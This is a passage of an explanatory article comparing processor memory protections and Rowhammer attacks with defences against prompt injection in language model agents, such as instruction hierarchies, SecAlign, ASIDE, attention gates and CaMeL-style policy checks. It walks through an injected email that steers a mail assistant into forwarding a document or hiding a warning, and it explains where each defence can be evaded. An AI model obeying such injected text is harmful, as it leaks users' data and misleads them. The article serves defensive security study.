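# How hardware isolation fails, and what that means for separating instructions from data in language models

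## How processors and language models separate commands from data

Hardware isolation is the security that a computer's processor provides. Its circuits check each access to memory to stop a program from running its data as code, reading another program's memory or taking over the operating system. Engineers have relied on these checks for decades, and attackers have published many ways past them. Language models have no comparable check. A model working for someone processes that person's instructions together with web pages, documents and messages that other people wrote, and it sometimes follows commands it finds in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Several of the fixes they propose are openly based on processor protections, so judging those fixes starts with understanding how processors separate instructions from data and what models have instead.

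### One memory for numbers and orders

In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann described a general-purpose computer in a report to the US Army, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. They began with separate memories for the numbers in a calculation and the orders that govern it, then merged them. Orders can be encoded as numbers, so one memory could hold both "if the machine can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

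Keeping numbers and orders in one memory saved equipment, and it also let programs change themselves. The designers gave the example of interpolation, which estimates a value that falls between the entries of a table. The program has to fetch the entries on either side, and it must calculate where they are. The design therefore included an order that writes a computed address into another order, so that one routine could serve for many sets of numbers. The machine distinguished orders from numbers by where its control unit was in the memory. The unit moved from place n to place n + 1 unless an order sent it elsewhere, and it treated whatever it reached as the next order.

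Almost every computer still works this way, and a well-known weakness of the arrangement is the buffer overflow. If a program copies a visitor's input into a reserved stretch of memory without checking its length, long input runs past the end and overwrites neighbouring values, including some that determine which instruction the processor runs next. If the input contains machine instructions and the new value points to them, the processor runs them. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) trace warnings about the problem to 1972 and count roughly three decades before a combination of defences contained it.

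One of those defences is in the page table, which the operating system keeps in memory. The processor uses this table to translate the addresses in a program into physical memory addresses. The table divides memory into blocks called pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and each entry gives a page's physical location and a few permission bits. On Intel and AMD processors, one bit records whether the page is present, another whether programs may write to it, and another whether ordinary programs may use it or only the operating system. For many years no bit controlled execution, so a program could run code from any page it could read.

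AMD added the missing bit in 2003, under the name no-execute or NX, and operating systems widely supported it from 2004. Intel calls it execute-disable. According to *execute-disable bit page protection*, a section of Intel's processor manual, a page with the bit set can be used only as data, and an attempt to run code from it causes a page fault, in which the processor abandons the instruction and hands control to the operating system. The hardware enforces the bit, but the operating system decides which pages have it set. Under the usual policy, abbreviated W^X, a page may be writable or executable but never both. An attacker who writes instructions into memory then cannot run them. Some legitimate programs also need to write code and then run it, such as web browsers, which compile scripts into machine code while running. A browser can follow the policy by asking the operating system to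 switch the page's permissions between the two steps.

Permission bits protect memory only if ordinary programs can't edit them. Processors therefore have at least two privilege modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that reconfigure the machine and access to pages reserved for the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, which allows both. A program that needs a file or a network connection makes a system call, which switches the processor to kernel mode at an entry point set by the kernel. Kernel code then checks whether the request is allowed. The page table, which holds the permission bits, is stored in pages reserved for the kernel. Those pages are still ordinary memory, so the permissions hold only as long as the memory keeps the values the kernel wrote.

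### Integrity, confidentiality and three kinds of attack

Integrity concerns who can change what a system does, and confidentiality concerns who can learn its secrets. A mechanism often protects only one of them. The no-execute bit protects only integrity, because it keeps an attacker's data from running as code but doesn't stop anyone from reading memory. The bit that reserves pages for the kernel protects both. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies both terms to language models, where integrity covers the correctness of outputs, stored memories and the arguments that a model passes to its tools, and confidentiality covers user data, credentials and the developer's hidden instructions.

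Three kinds of attack on hardware isolation need a definition at this point.

A fault attack makes hardware store or compute a wrong value. In Rowhammer, for instance, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacking program may stay within its permissions while the flipped bits change the values that define those permissions.

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time an operation takes, from which an observer can infer protected information. Some of the most serious side channels come from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions based on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can still affect how long later operations take.

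A data-only attack runs no foreign code and changes only the data that legitimate code acts on. For example, if an attacker overwrites the value recording whether a user is an administrator, the program's own code will grant that user administrator access. W^X does not prevent this. It also did not stop code reuse, in which attackers string together instructions that are already in memory and executable. Pant and colleagues list code reuse among the ways around the no-execute bit.

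### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each number into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand values. The conversion depends only on the token, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email.

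Pant and colleagues compared the vocabulary of public collections of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to models, with that of 50,000 user messages. Across three tokenisers, between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, which rules out sorting commands from data by their words.

The model then combines the embeddings through a calculation called attention. At each layer it updates the vector at a given position by mixing in vectors from that position and earlier ones, in proportions that it works out from the vectors themselves. Pant and colleagues write the mixture at position c as two sums:

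mixture at c = Σ (j in T) α_cj · W · h_j + Σ (j in U) α_cj · W · h_j

Here h_j is the vector at position j, W is a matrix of values fixed in training, and α_cj is the share of attention that position c gives to position j. T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones. The analyst makes this split, but the model computes a single sum that includes the user's words and a stranger's in the same way.

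To calculate the shares, the model exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the shares add up to one and depend only on the differences between scores. *Heads of Security* (2026) illustrates the effect with an idealised attention head, one of many units that perform this calculation. The head gives equally high scores to an instruction from the user and to one in a tool's output, so both receive the same share of attention. The paper proposes adding a learned bias that depends on where the text came from. In the illustration, this leaves 99 per cent of the head's attention on the user's instruction. If each instruction were a single token, that would require a score gap of about 4.6, since e to the power 4.6 is roughly 99. A wider gap would reduce the tool instruction's share further, but no finite gap would bring it to zero. The paper acknowledges that real models also spread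 instruction-following over many heads and layers.

Chat systems give the model some help by adding role tags, special tokens that mark where the developer's instructions, the user's turn or a tool's output begins. Researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, holds that nobody can forge them, because the tokeniser keeps them out of message contents. Pant and colleagues say they can be forged, because they belong to the same vocabulary as all other tokens and an attacker can type them. Whether an attacker can forge a tag probably depends on whether the deployment's software converts a typed imitation into the real token, which careful software does not do.

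Penman points out that even genuine tags mark only the boundaries between turns, and that everything inside a turn is plain text. A "system note" that an attacker types into a web page therefore looks just like a real one. The model also has to track whose turn it is using the same learned calculation that processes the rest of the text, and Penman cites reports of frontier models confusing their own turns with the user's.

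### Prompt injection and the mail assistant

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from someone it serves. The software developer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database runs part of the input as a command. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "indirect prompt injection" only for text that arrives inside a document, web page, email or tool result that the application fetched.

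The best-known response is the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. It ranks the sources of text (system, then user, then tool output), and developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The ranking resembles privilege modes, but it depends on the model's training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security groups, describes the confinement this provides as "probabilistic at best".

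An assistant that summarises a user's inbox and can also send mail is an example of an agent, a system that runs in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop step by step. The surrounding software puts the developer's instructions and the user's request in a list and passes the list to the model. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a request to read the inbox. The software carries out the call, adds the messages to the list and passes the whole list back to the model.

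One of the messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence asking the assistant to forward a document that the user received last week. The model may then produce the summary the user wanted, or it may call the sending tool. That call would have the same form as one the user had asked for, and it may not show whose words prompted it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, so this arrangement is common.

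The stranger only needs to send one email, and needs no access to the model or the mail server. The consequences depend mostly on the assistant's tools. If the assistant cannot send email, it could at worst write a misleading summary. Once it can, prompt injection becomes a problem of authorisation, of who may cause an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms.

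If a stranger gets the assistant to forward a document from this inbox, the disclosure breaches confidentiality and the stranger's influence over the assistant breaches integrity. Either breach can also occur without the other. A message that gets the assistant to leave a bank's warning out of the summary damages integrity without revealing any secrets. Confidentiality alone is breached when an eavesdropper infers something about the mail from the timing of the assistant's replies.

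The surrounding software can identify which message came from the stranger. It could attach a trust label to each token, recording whether the token came from a trusted source. Penman observes that any information the software has about a text's origin normally reaches the model only as more text.

### The no-execute bit as a hypothesis

Several authors have compared this situation with the processor's. Narisetty and colleagues place prompt injection last in a series of confusions between control and data. They list bounds checks and W^X as the fixes for buffer overflows and fixed-structure queries as the fix for SQL injection, but mark the fix for prompt injection as "open". They conclude from the earlier cases that recognising malicious input failed and changing the structure worked. Pant and colleagues pair shared memory with the shared embedding space, the program counter (the register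 that holds the address of the next instruction) with attention, and the no-execute (NX) bit with an "architectural separation" that they mark as proposed. They add that the analogy is meant to explain and motivate, and is not part of their proof. Penman goes furthest, with a section titled "An NX bit for language models".

The comparison with processors suggests a testable hypothesis: if the surrounding software labels untrusted text as untrusted, and the text cannot alter that label, the model will treat the text as data as reliably as a processor treats a no-execute page as data.

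Penman's experiments give the claim some support. The method adds a learned adjustment to the model's internal vectors at the marked positions, and no input text can create or remove the mark. On AlpacaFarm, a standard set of test tasks, attacks written without knowledge of the defence succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time on the unprotected model and 0.5 per cent of the time with the mark. A processor can still read a no-execute page as data, so the comparison requires that the model can still read marked text. When asked to quote 500 marked passages, the model reproduced every one exactly.

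An attacker who used the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that would defeat the mark did far better, succeeding on 72 per cent of 50 items. After Penman trained the defence against such strings, the rate fell to 14 per cent. The stranger writing to the inbox would not normally have the weights, so the 72 per cent rate does not predict how often attacks in ordinary mail would succeed. It is still strong evidence against saying that the mark works "dependably". By comparison, a working processor will not run code from a no-execute page, whatever bytes an attacker puts there.

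Penman's own description contains the likely reason. The input cannot change the mark, but it does influence the internal states from which the model computes its response to the mark. In a processor, reading a byte and executing it are separate operations, and the processor checks whether execution is allowed beforehand, regardless of what the byte contains. A model has no separate operation for obeying. It reads the stranger's sentence through attention whether it then summarises the sentence or acts on it. This makes the pairing of attention with the program counter the weakest entry in Pant and colleagues' list, because a program counter points to one place at a time and the processor can check permission before executing what is there.

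Pant and colleagues conclude more generally that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together. They argue in part that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker has an unlimited supply. This shows that training alone cannot guarantee a model is safe, but not that every such model must fail. They also exempt designs that attach a permanent label to each embedding, provided that users cannot alter the label and every layer preserves it. Penman's figures suggest that putting the label beyond an attacker's reach is not enough to justify the exemption, and that something must also force the model to respect the label.

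A database can separate a query from its input because SQL has a grammar, but Narisetty and colleagues note that natural language has no grammar that does this. Users also sometimes want the assistant to act on what it reads. For example, a user may tell it to do whatever the accountant's latest message asks, which it could not do under a rule that nothing in the inbox can ever count as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a browser loading new scripts while it runs, which browsers allow under restrictions, and calls for a deterministic way to decide when following a new instruction is safe. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

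That conjecture is a reason to borrow a different boundary from the processor, the one between user mode and kernel mode. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls and the software around it to the kernel. On this reading, ordinary software outside the model should stop the stranger when the assistant tries to send mail. This is external enforcement, whereas an architectural defence such as Penman's mark changes how the model itself represents or routes text according to its source.

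The no-execute bit worked as its designers intended, but attackers turned to code that was already executable. A fix for the mail assistant can fail in a similar way if the stranger gets a harmful result from text that the model correctly handles as data. It can also fail if the model obeys the stranger's sentence despite the label.

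## How the proposed fixes work and what each one guarantees

To judge a proposed fix, we first need to know what enforces the boundary. In the mail assistant, software marks the stranger's message as untrusted, and either software or the model then has to act on that mark. Ordinary code does the marking, so engineers can make it work the same way for every message. They can do the same for the second step if ordinary code handles it too, but if that step relies on the model's training, tests can check it on only a sample of messages.

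The proposals that work inside the model all attach a trust label to text and train the model to respond to it. Careful software can guarantee the label by setting it according to where the text came from and preventing anything in the text from changing it, but the response depends on what the model learned in training. The proposals differ in how the label reaches the model, and therefore in how much the training has to accomplish. External enforcement uses ordinary code for the response too, but only for the model's actions, not for what it writes.

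### Role tags and hierarchy training

The instruction hierarchy changes the least of the proposed fixes. It keeps the model's design and role tags, and trains the model to rank those tags. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the paper that introduced it, compares existing models to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, so a stranger's text has the same privileges as the owner's.

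OpenAI's researchers generated synthetic examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 on them, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce answers that people prefer. Developers have since added levels to the hierarchy. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, ranks system, developer, user, assistant and tool in that order. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train frontier models to follow the hierarchy, and acknowledges that the method relies heavily on the behaviour carrying over to situations unlike the training tasks.

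The software around the model assigns a role to each piece of text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because a model trained this way gives more influence to text with a privileged tag. If the mail assistant's software pasted a stranger's message into the user's turn, the training would lead the model to give that message more influence. The paper also argues that models learn some of this deference even without dedicated training, because they learn from chat logs in which the system prompt is almost always obeyed.

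Roles are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the set of roles, so a developer who later wants another level of trust has no tag for it. In the mail assistant, a message from the user's accountant and one from a stranger both arrive as tool output.

An instruction hierarchy lets the model follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits what the higher-ranked ones ask for. *Heads of Security* contrasts this with a stricter rule, instruction-data separation, under which the model may read external text but may never obey it. The hierarchy suits a user who wants the assistant to do whatever their accountant asks, but it requires the model to recognise whose text it is reading and judge whether a request fits the user's wishes. The model learned to do both from examples, and it is not guaranteed to do either correctly.

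### Fine-tuning a model to ignore injected instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims to meet the stricter rule. The paper places prompt injection in a long series of failures in which commands and data shared a channel. Early telephone exchanges used a 2600-hertz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, and a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the same tone. Telephone companies eventually put signals and voices on separate channels. Databases added prepared statements, in which the program passes the query template and the visitor's input as separate arguments.

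StruQ copies the prepared statement's interface. An application passes in an instruction and some data separately, and a program called the front end combines them into the model's input, marking the start of each part with reserved tokens. The front end deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until none is left, since removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. It also removes doubled hash marks, because the researchers found that an imitation marker built from them could still fool the model to some extent.

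This guarantees that the data section contains no reserved token, whatever the stranger writes. The similarity to a database ends there, because a database that receives a prepared statement keeps the template and the input apart while it works, whereas StruQ's front end joins its two inputs into one sequence. The model therefore still has to learn what the markers between them mean. The reserved tokens start with the embeddings of the ordinary text they replace, so the marker for an instruction has the same initial values as the word "instruction" until training changes them.

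For that training, Chen and colleagues took a public collection of instructions, input data and good answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they appended an instruction from another example to the data. In the last quarter, they put a fake answer and fake markers before the extra instruction, to make it look like a new turn. (Examples without any data stayed as they were.) The target answer always responds to the genuine instruction. If x is the input with the injection and y_w is the desired answer, training minimises

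loss = −log p(y_w | x)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Minimising the loss makes the desired answer more likely.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) identifies a gap in this objective, which omits the undesired answer, y_l, that responds to the injected instruction. In a classifier with two categories, making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different answers of length L. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token answers, so raising the probability of one good answer has little effect on any particular bad one.

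SecAlign trains on both answers. In one of the paper's examples, the genuine instruction asks for a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and the injected text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The desired answer is the function, and the undesired answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write these pairs by hand, because each injected instruction comes from another example that already has an answer. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another:

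r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

loss = −log σ(β · (r(y_w) − r(y_l)))

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref gives those of a frozen copy from before training. Comparing the two discourages the model from drifting too far from the copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which SecAlign sets to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both r values are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. When r(y_w) exceeds r(y_l) by 40, the loss is about 0.02. The loss keeps falling as this gap widens but never reaches zero, so the undesired answer never becomes impossible.

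In the paper's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, StruQ's training brought the average log probability of the undesired answer to about −140, and SecAlign's brought it to about −300. These probabilities are very small, but they apply to particular answers to particular inputs. An attacker chooses a different input x and may accept any of many harmful answers.

SecAlign's training examples always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version, reports that models had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last in the final message. When a system prompt contained instructions and the user's request followed it, the model ignored the user and returned nothing. The label had been correct throughout, but position was an easier clue, and the loss was the same whichever one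 the model used. The new recipe puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and takes its example answers from the model being trained instead of from an older one.

Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted data its own role, called "input". *SecPO* (2026), which continues this line of work, notes that the existing tool role could serve as well. Chen and colleagues assume in Meta-SecAlign that the agent knows which inputs are trustworthy and assigns the roles correctly, and that the software library prevents text from escaping its role. They add that fake markers inside the data may still fool the model into treating the text as trusted, even though its real label has not changed.

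*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) objects that the scheme is circular, because a system would have to identify hostile content before marking it, and identifying hostile content was the original problem. This objection is too strong for the mail assistant, because its software can mark every message that comes from the inbox without knowing whether it is malicious. The objection has more force when origins mix, as when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request or asks the assistant to follow a document, because someone then has to decide where the boundary lies before any label can mark it.

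### Segment embeddings

Role markers sit at the edges of a passage. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the signal weak, because only a few tokens carry it and it is likely to fade over a long text, such as a novel the model has to summarise. They propose labelling every token instead.

Alongside the table of token embeddings, Wu and colleagues add a second, much smaller one with a row for each kind of source: system, user, data and the model's own output. The software tags each position m with its source, h_m, and the model adds that source's row to the token's own embedding:

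input at m = E_tok[x_m] + E_seg[h_m]

Here x_m is the token at that position, E_tok is the usual embedding table and E_seg is the new one. Suppose embeddings had only two values, "send" had the embedding (3, 1) and the row for data was (0.5, −0.2). "Send" in a stranger's email would then enter the model as their sum, (3.5, 0.8). A real table has one row for each source and one column for each value in an embedding. With four sources and 4,096 values, it adds 16,384 parameters, a tiny number compared with the billions in a model.

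The application can set the tag based on whether text came from the user or from a retrieved document. It doesn't need to read the text to do this, and the text can't change the tag. This architectural defence provides a stronger label than a marker at the start of a passage, because the model doesn't have to carry the label forward across thousands of tokens.

The model still has to learn what the label means. Adding (0.5, −0.2) does not by itself make a word less authoritative, and if the training examples rewarded obedience to the data segment, the same design would produce a model that followed instructions found there. Wu and colleagues train the new table together with all the model's other weights. Only some of their training sets include malicious instructions. A developer can also split the data category, for instance into web pages and tool results, but the model then needs training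 examples that show how to treat each kind.

### ASIDE: rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also labels every token at the input, but with a fixed operation that adds no parameters. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged.

For a two-dimensional vector, the rotation is

(x1, x2) → (−x2, x1)

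so that "send", with the embedding (3, 1), becomes (−1, 3) in a stranger's email. The length stays the same: 3² + 1² and (−1)² + 3² are both 10. The two vectors are at right angles, because their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation loses no information either, since turning the vector back recovers the original. A real embedding has thousands of values, which ASIDE takes in pairs and rotates in the same way:

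(x1, x2, x3, x4, …) → (−x2, x1, −x4, x3, …)

The researchers considered learning a separate embedding for each token when it appears as data. This would have doubled the embedding table, and training it would have required a lot of text that marks each token's role, which ordinary web text doesn't do. They also tried other angles on one model, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

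The deployer sets the labels. In the paper's example, an email program marks the user's request as an instruction and every message in the inbox as data. Because the program labels everything from outside as data, an attacker "cannot prevent the rotation". This guarantee covers only the input to the first layer, but it holds for any text and requires no training. The rotated embedding of "send" is always at right angles to the ordinary one. The construction does not guarantee that it is far from the ordinary embedding of every other word, although near-matches are unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

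The model must be trained to treat rotated embeddings as data, since rotation alone does not stop it from following instructions. Zverev and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with the instructions in their normal form and the accompanying material rotated. The model learns to carry out the instructions and to treat the rotated text as material to work on. None of the examples contains an attack, so the researchers rely on this behavior extending to instructions hidden in rotated text.

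To test whether the model uses the rotation that labels text as data, researchers gave injected instructions in the data ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones. With the wording unchanged, the model followed the instructions almost twice as often, so the rotation does influence its behaviour. But the model sometimes followed rotated instructions too, which could not happen if rotation worked like a no-execute bit.

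### Heads of Security: gates on attention

Segment embeddings and ASIDE change the input once, before the first layer. *Heads of Security* applies the label again in every layer by changing how each head divides its attention among tokens.

Every token belongs to one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the text the model generates. The untrusted channel holds tool outputs, and the template channel holds role tags and similar markers. The surrounding software assigns tokens to channels, which can take some care. In a test on simulated websites, the researchers marked everything that site users could write as untrusted and the rest of each page as trusted.

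If s_j is a head's score for position j, the defence adds log σ(g_j) to it, where g_j is a learned number and σ is the same function as in SecAlign's loss. The share of attention that goes to position j is then

share of j = e^(s_j + log σ(g_j)) / Σ_k e^(s_k + log σ(g_k))

Since e^(log σ(g)) is simply σ(g), this equals

share of j = σ(g_j) · e^(s_j) / Σ_k σ(g_k) · e^(s_k)

Adding the logarithm before the exponential therefore multiplies each position's weight by a gate, σ(g), with a value between 0 and 1.

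If an attention head gives equal scores to the user's request and to an instruction in a stranger's message, each gets half of the attention without gates. With a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the message, the request gets 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, and the message gets 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. Only the ratio between the gates matters, so gates of 0.5 and 0.05 would give the same split. Every gate starts training at about 0.73, and because equal gates cancel, the attention weights are unchanged at that point.

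The gate depends on the channel of the token that is attending as well as that of the token it attends to. With three channels, each head needs a table of 3 × 3 = 9 gates. The larger model in the paper, Llama-3.3-70B, has 80 layers with 64 heads in each, so the total is

80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 parameters

The researchers freeze all of the model's original weights and train only the gates, using the same type of preference data and the same loss as SecAlign. The released SecAlign version of the same model trained 349 million parameters. The researchers argue that training only the gates gives the model fewer ways to learn shortcuts like the one that made SecAlign models ignore the last instruction.

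σ(g) never reaches 0 for any finite g, so a closed gate weakens a connection without removing it. In the example, the message's instruction would regain an equal share if its score rose by log 10, or about 2.3. The score depends partly on vectors computed from the message, so the stranger's choice of words can help offset the gate.

A hard mask completely blocks attention between chosen positions. Language models already use one to stop each position from attending to later positions. They add minus infinity to the attention score, so its exponential is exactly zero and no other score can restore the connection. Developers could mask untrusted text the same way, but if they did so in every head, an assistant could not read the email it was supposed to summarise. If they masked only some heads, the assistant could still read the email, but an unmasked head could copy its content into a later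 position, where the masked heads could read it. Soft gates let the model use untrusted text, so they can't guarantee that it won't follow instructions in that text.

Training also determines whether each gate shifts attention towards untrusted text or away from it. In both of the paper's models, most heads shifted attention away, but a minority shifted it towards the untrusted text. With only the gates of that minority active, the smaller model flagged injected instructions more often than the original model did, so those heads seem to help it detect injections. Replacing the learned gates with one shared value for all heads worsened the balance between security and usefulness. The defence therefore depends on training to find a better setting than closing every gate on untrusted text.

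Untrusted text can't enter the trusted channel directly, but it can influence what the model writes, and the model's output is trusted. If the assistant writes itself a note paraphrasing a request in the untrusted text, the note gets the trusted label. Segment embeddings, by contrast, give generated text its own category. In both designs, the label records who produced the tokens, not whose ideas they express.

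### External enforcement

External enforcement puts a rule in code rather than in the assistant's prompt. The code runs after the model proposes an action and before the action is carried out. By contrast, the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep their standing guidance, including security advice, in text files that the model reads. Only the model applies that guidance, so later text can override it.

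Such systems generally have two components. One labels each piece of data with its source and carries the label along as the data moves through the program. The other intercepts every tool call and checks the labels on its arguments against a policy. A policy for the mail assistant might allow a message from the inbox to supply text for a summary but not to determine who receives an email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. Tallam and Miller (2025) describe the design in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, which proposes adapting it for companies. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted content and must return its results in a fixed format. Each value carries a label with its origin and permitted uses, and every tool call must pass a policy check before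 it runs. The untrusted content therefore reaches the quarantined model but not the privileged model, which chooses the steps.

Labels on values are not enough if untrusted text can influence choices. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of a tool name that comes from a trusted list, although the model picked that tool because of something in a document that an attacker could edit. The characters are trusted and the choice is not. Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, therefore tracks what may have influenced each part of a call. For any field that affects the outcome, such as a recipient or a file path, it enforces the rule

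W ↛ X unless W → D → X

W is text that an attacker could have written, X is the protected field, and D is a typed release, which is a narrow value that trusted code has checked and approved for that one field. A similar rule covers whether the call should happen at all, because a call can have correct arguments even if nobody asked for it.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send an invoice to the address in a customer's latest message. A blanket ban on untrusted arguments would prevent this. Under CXI's rule, trusted code could extract the address, check it against the policy and release it for the recipient field. The release would not let text in the message change the attachment or trigger a second email. If the user had asked only for a summary, a request in the message to forward a document would fail because no trusted source had authorised sending anything.

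CXI makes these decisions in a fixed order. It first converts the proposed call into a standard description, so that every later check refers to the same action. It then checks the protected fields, followed by any content that the receiving program will interpret, such as a shell command or a change to a file. Next it requires a single-use permission for that particular call and uses up the permission before running the tool. CXI refuses the call if anything is unknown or ambiguous, including a field that the policy does not mention.

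With this arrangement, the response to the label no longer depends on training. Even if the stranger gets the model to propose forwarding the document, the code will block the call as it would any other unauthorised call, a guarantee that none of the in-model proposals offers.

The guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gate and the components the gate relies on are trustworthy. Santos-Grueiro lists these as the policy, the provenance tracking, the code that approves releases and the runtime. The gate also needs protection from the agent. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could reach the other. Even a protected gate won't block a harmful action if the policy allows it.

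External enforcement also covers only what passes through it. If a message persuades the assistant to leave a bank's warning out of a summary, there is no tool call to refuse. *Heads of Security* makes this point about CaMeL, and Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer to the user. Santos-Grueiro excludes the quality of the assistant's work from what CXI claims to guarantee. Only a defence inside the model can make a misleading summary less likely, which is a good reason to use both kinds. An assessor should still keep them separate in the threat model, because a low attack success rate is evidence of how the model has learned to respond and cannot replace a check that code performs every time.

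### Guaranteed and learned properties

The guarantees below assume that the surrounding software works correctly and assigns each source the right label.

| Proposal | Who sets the label | Can untrusted text alter the label? | Guaranteed by construction | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags with hierarchy training | The software that builds the conversation | No, if typed imitations never become real tags | Where each genuine turn begins and ends | What the roles mean, which source prevails and whether two instructions conflict |
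| StruQ | The front end | No; it deletes reserved markers from data | No reserved token appears in the data | Ignoring instructions after the data marker |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | The application, through markers or an "input" role | No, if the library keeps text inside its role | The data stays in its assigned section | Preferring the answer to the genuine instruction |
| Segment embeddings | The application, for every token | No | Every token's input includes the vector for its source | The vectors themselves and how the model reacts to them |
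| ASIDE | The deployer, for every token | No | Every data embedding is rotated by 90 degrees before the first layer | Treating rotated text as material and not as instructions |
| Heads of Security | The surrounding software, for every token | No, but it can influence the model's output, which counts as trusted | The gate for each pair of channels applies in every head and layer, and never fully closes | The size of each gate and the attention scores it multiplies |
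| External enforcement | Code that tracks where values came from and what influenced them | No, if the tracking misses nothing | A call that the policy forbids does not run | What the model proposes, extracts and writes |

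## Hardware faults that change permissions in memory

An attacker cannot reprogram the circuits that check permissions, but the page table those circuits read is stored in ordinary memory. If a value in that table changes, the processor will still work as designed but will enforce the wrong rule.

A fault can also change the physical location in a page-table entry and leave the permission bits intact. Suppose an entry lets a program read and write page 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the leftmost bit flips, the location becomes 1101, or page 13. When the program uses the same address as before, the processor finds that the entry allows the access, and the program reads or writes page 13, which may not belong to it. If page 13 holds part of a page table, the program can write new entries there and give itself any permission. The processor would still enforce the no-execute bit and the bit that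 reserves pages for the kernel, but the attacker would choose their values.

Ordinary programs cannot write to the page table, but Rowhammer lets them cause such a flip without writing to it. Before Rowhammer, these flips had long seemed to happen only by chance.

### How activating one row changes another

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row at regular intervals. To read from a row, the memory first activates it, which copies the whole row into a buffer. Each activation also makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same row often enough before the neighbours' next refresh, a cell in one of them can end up with the wrong value.

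*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) was the first systematic measurement of bit flips caused by repeatedly activating nearby rows of memory. Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused bit flips in 110. The most vulnerable module needed about 139,000 activations to produce a flip.

In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien, of Google's security team Project Zero, used the effect to attack the page table. Their program had the operating system map the same data at many different addresses, which filled much of the memory with page tables. It then activated rows until a bit flipped in a page table entry. With so many page tables in memory, the altered entry had a good chance of pointing to another page table, which the program could then edit. This gave an ordinary program access to all of the machine's physical memory, including the kernel's.

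Newer memory packs its cells more tightly and generally needs fewer activations to flip a bit. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 10,000 for DDR4, the generation after the one Kim and colleagues tested, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power version. The typical figure was about 11,000 on the graphics cards that Hu, Brown and colleagues tested.

### Refresh, error correction and counting

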